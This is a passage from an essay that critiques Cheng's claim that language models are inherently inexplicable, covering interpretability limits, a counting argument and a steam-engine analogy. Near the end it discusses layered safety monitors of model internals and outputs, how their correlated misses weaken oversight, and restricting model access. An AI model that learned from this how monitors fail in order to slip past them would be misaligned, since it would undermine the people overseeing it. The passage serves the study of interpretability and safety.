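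GPT-4's own code and weights are a set of rules that matches it exactly. A person can read any single line of them, such as an instruction to multiply two numbers. Cheng could correctly reply that nobody can take in the whole, but the argument would then depend on the length of the rules, which was Bowman's point, and no longer on expert systems.

Cheng expects this objection and denies that length is the main obstacle. He retells an ancient Chinese story about a butcher, Cook Ding, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the force he applies and much else. Each of these depends on the others and changes continuously, so Cheng thinks separate rules could never capture the skill. This may be a good reason to doubt if-then rules, but people have other ways of describing things that depend on each other. In Newton's theory, every planet pulls on every other,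 and one short formula describes all these pulls. Cheng would call that formula an approximation of a continuous reality, but it is accurate enough to send a spacecraft to another planet.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument could show. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model does, the rules might still cover its valuable abilities. For example, Haiku plans a rhyme before it starts a line, which old expert systems couldn't do, and researchers have partly explained how it does this.

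Cheng also argues that three ways around the problem fail. He says a model can't explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about what such a system can prove, and a computer program can print a complete copy of its own code. He says using a larger model to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because someone must then explain the larger model. But OpenAI could check GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons against the neurons' real activity without knowing how GPT-4 wrote them. Finally, Cheng doubts that people and models could succeed together, since neither can explain itself, but people can understand other things, such as clocks, without understanding their own brains.

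Cheng cites a better argument for impossibility, a theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. A simplified version of the idea needs only counting. Suppose that a model's weights take n bits to write down and that each of the 2ⁿ possible settings behaves differently. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions are more than 10 bits shorter than the weights, so fewer than one model in 1,000 can have an exact description that short.

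Training doesn't choose weights at random, so real models may have much more structure than most of those in the count. A short explanation can also be very useful without being exact. The rules of Othello fit on a page, and predicting that Othello-GPT's top choice will follow them is wrong only about once in 10,000 moves. But those exceptions matter to someone who needs to know that a model will never do something. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to ruling out behaviour with a simple explanation, but a much smaller one to predicting what a model usually does.

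### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Optimists often answer that people have used machines before without understanding them. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they knew how, and that trying to find out led to thermodynamics. Cheng uses the same history to argue that practice comes first and that theory may never catch up. He also quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, which made a less reassuring comparison to flying 747s with the Wright brothers' understanding of aviation.

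Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that theory can catch up but may do so too late. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set the company a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This is more modest than full understanding. Amodei wanted something like a medical scan, which lets a doctor find a tumour without knowing what every cell in the body does. The goal would be more realistic if Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job. But even Anthropic's newer Jacobian lens might miss harmful behaviour.

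Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has already settled for a partial understanding of these models. The best reason to do so is that developers can combine it with other safeguards. Suppose one monitor checks a model's internals, another checks its output, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if they miss the same actions, the two together still miss 10%. To tell which case is closer to the truth, developers need to understand why each monitor fails.

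Cheng advises assuming that a model can't be trusted and limiting what it can do, for example by restricting its access to files and other systems. These limits work even if nobody can explain the model, but they make it less useful, because an assistant without access to a user's files can't organise them.

The history of steam engines offers more support for optimism than Cheng allows. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to how much of its heat any engine can turn into work. In modern terms,

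efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures count up from absolute zero. If the steam is at 450 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, no engine can turn more than a third of the heat into work, whatever its design. Nobody had to follow individual molecules to discover this. A simple law can therefore rule something out even in a system far too complicated to describe in full.

No one has found a comparable law for what language models will or won't do. The formulas that forecast a model's loss come closest, since they also ignore the details and describe an average. An average is enough for an engine, because no single molecule much affects how it runs, but a language model can behave well in millions of conversations and still do serious harm in one.
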